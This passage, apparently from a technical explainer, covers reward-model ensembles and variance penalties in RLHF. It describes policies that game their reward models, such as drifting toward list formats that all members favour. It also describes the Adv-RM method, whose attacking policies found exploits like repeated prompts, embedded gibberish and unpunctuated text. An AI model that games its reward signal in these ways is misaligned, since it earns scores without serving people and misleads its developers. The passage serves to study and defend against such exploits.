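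If most errors are specific to one member, close agreement usually means a small error. But averaging the members' scores reduces only these separate errors, so when a search selects responses with high average scores, a larger share of their error is common to all members. In a simple example, true rewards and each model's errors are normally distributed with variance 1, and the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.5. If a single reward model chooses the best of 16 responses, it overrates the winner by 1.25 points on average, and other members would share half of that error. Using the mean of five members reduces the winner's average error to 0.84 but raises the shared part from 0.62 to 0.70. The ensemble still chooses better responses, with an average true gain of 1.40 instead of 1.25, but disagreement can't reveal five-sixths of the remaining error.

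A variance penalty pushes further in that direction. Suppose a policy can increase two features of its responses by amounts $z_1$ and $z_2$. The members' weights on each feature average 1, with independent standard deviations of 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. A cost of $0.05(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$ stands in for the KL penalty. The policy then maximises

$$z_1 + z_2 - \lambda(z_1^2 + 0.01z_2^2) - 0.05(z_1^2+z_2^2),$$

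which gives $z_1 = 1/(0.1+2\lambda)$ and $z_2 = 1/(0.1+0.02\lambda)$. The last two rows below give the true reward if people value one feature at 1 point per unit and the other at −0.2.

| | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, on which members disagree | 10 | 0.9 |
| Second feature, on which members agree | 10 | 9.1 |
| Standard deviation of members' scores | 10 | 1.3 |
| True reward if people dislike the first feature | 8.0 | 8.9 |
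| True reward if people dislike the second feature | 8.0 | −0.9 |

With the penalty, the policy almost stops using the disputed feature but keeps exploiting the agreed one. This helps if the members' agreement is justified and does serious harm if it isn't. The spread of the scores falls from 10 to 1.3 in both cases, so the penalty would look equally successful to a developer who watches only disagreement.

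### Searching for disagreement deliberately

One later approach uses disagreement to find faults in a reward model before training the policy. The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Adv-RM) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that attacks a reward model $r_1$ with the help of a second, $r_2$. While $r_1$ scores a response above the ordinary policy's average for that prompt, the attacking policy's reward is

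$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

with $\lambda$ usually greater than 1. Responses that don't reach the average earn less than any that do.

The large weight on $r_2$ was essential. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, an attack counted as successful if $r_1$ scored the response above average while its true reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts, compared with only 16% when the two reward models had equal weights, which amounts to maximising the gap between them. The researchers had expected this problem, since two models may both score a response highly and differ only in how highly. High disagreement alone was therefore a poor sign that a response was bad, even when a policy had been trained to produce it.

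In the same experiment, the correlation between disagreement and the true reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on those from the attacking policy. The researchers conclude that uncertainty is informative only when it is high, and that penalising it on ordinary responses may just add noise. This favours a penalty that starts above an alarm threshold over one that applies to every response. However, the −0.70 may somewhat overstate how informative disagreement is. The attack keeps $r_1$ high, so a larger gap mostly means a lower score from $r_2$, and part of the correlation may only show that $r_2$ judged these responses correctly.

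Attacks also worked on reward models that led RewardBench. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. One of the three models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Few of the attacks transferred to other models. This is expected because the search looks for responses that a second model scores low.

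The researchers repaired a reward model by pairing about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses, marking the attacks as rejected and retraining from scratch. This needed no new human labels. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on conventional reward models, although their best performance rose only a little. In the experiment with a known true reward, the method did at least as well as both an ensemble's mean and its mean minus the standard deviation. The process took about three times the compute of standard RLHF.

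Adv-RM has one advantage over a penalty, which is that it corrects the reward model instead of only steering the policy away from the reward model's faults. But it treats any response with a large gap as bad, so an unusual but good response could enter the training data as a rejected one. It also can't find a response like A, because the second reward model would give A a high score too, and the attacking policy would lose reward for producing it.

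### Other meanings of disagreement and other ways to weight models

The same formulas can serve a different purpose when the scores come from people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, which first appeared in March, propose a way to choose among responses when annotators have different preferences. Given $n$ ratings $R_i$ of a response, DARC calculates

$$V_\beta = -\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\beta R_i}\Big).$$

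For small $\beta$, the formula is approximately the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the lowest rating, so it connects all three rules that Coste and colleagues tested. With $\beta = 1$, responses A and B would score 3.0 and 2.2. Choosing A would be sensible if the ratings came from five representative users, because everyone would be fairly satisfied with it, but agreement among the predictions of five reward models doesn't show that anyone would be satisfied.

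Ratings from several people are rarely available, so DARC's automated tests instead rewrite a response several times in the same style, score every version with a reward model and take the standard deviation of the scores. This measures one model's sensitivity to wording, not disagreement within an ensemble. Its rank correlation with disagreement among human raters was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average reward.

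In the human evaluation, DARC's best version raised the average rating from 7.56 for ordinary best-of-n to 8.08. The gain was about 0.1 on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least, and about 1.0 where they disagreed most. These are good results for handling differences in taste, but they don't show that the method detects novelty, because people can disagree strongly about a familiar kind of answer. An optional version combines three reward models, but Zou and colleagues evaluated it with the same models that chose the responses, so an error shared by all three would count as an improvement.

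Another approach is to learn how much to trust each model. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) choose among candidate responses by a weighted sum of several models' scores. Their method, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP), fits the weights on a small set of examples with known answers and has no penalty for disagreement. A weight can be negative, which is useful when a model is wrong more often than chance. In a test with artificial reward models on multiple-choice questions, a model's fitted weight became negative when its accuracy fell below about 40%.

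Wang and colleagues combined four small language models' average log-probabilities per token into a weighted score for answers to school maths problems, fitting the weights on 200 questions. When the weakest model generated the candidates, choosing the one with the highest score gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for a single sample and 59.4% for the best of the simpler best-of-n rules. When the strongest model generated them, the weighted method reached 84.3% and the best simpler rule 84.5%. The gain depends on how many errors there are to correct, and these were small models on an easy benchmark.

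Their theory also shows how correlation limits a weighted ensemble. For questions with two possible answers and equally good models whose scores are normally distributed, the best achievable accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}/\sigma_0)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effective number of independent models, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is calculated from the correlation between their scores using the formula that Kohli applied to judges. $\sigma_0$ is the noise in each model's score relative to the average margin by which it favours the right answer. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, one model is right 84% of the time and five independent models are right 99% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, five models are right only 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

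The labelled examples give SLOP information that disagreement alone can't provide. If one model's scores are often misleading, its weight will fall even if the others agree with it. But each model has a single weight for all responses, so SLOP can't correct the error if every model scores one unusual kind of response wrongly and the rest well.

### Signs that a penalty is failing

A developer should plot the mean score, the disagreement among the reward models and the penalised reward separately, because the penalised reward alone can hide what the policy is doing. The most worrying pattern is a rising mean score with low, steady disagreement while the style of the responses drifts. For example, about half of the dialogue responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments became lists, and the reward models may all score such a change highly.

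A stronger penalty won't fix this. At $\lambda = 0.5$, response A loses 0.002 points, and even at $\lambda = 50$ it would lose only 0.2. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble. People can compare responses from successive saved versions of the policy with those of the starting policy. The sample should include responses with high scores and low disagreement, because labelling only the disputed responses would miss the problem. If people's preference for the new responses stalls or falls while the mean score keeps rising, the developer should return to an earlier version and add the bad responses to the reward models' training data.

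A penalty can also be too strong. The policy then stops improving early, with a flat mean score and a KL divergence that barely grows. The reward curves alone don't show whether this is the right place to stop. A direct test is to continue training from the same point with half the penalty and have people compare the two policies. If they prefer the policy with the weaker penalty, the original penalty was blocking real improvements.

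Developers can next check which responses lose the most reward. If they all belong to a few prompts, arbitrary constants in the ensemble members' scores may be causing the disagreement, and subtracting a reference score should remove it. If people like many of the heavily penalised responses, the policy has probably found good behaviour that the reward models haven't learned to judge. Labelling those responses and retraining the ensemble is then better than weakening the penalty, because a weaker penalty would also let through bad responses on which the models disagree just as much. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain them on new labels.
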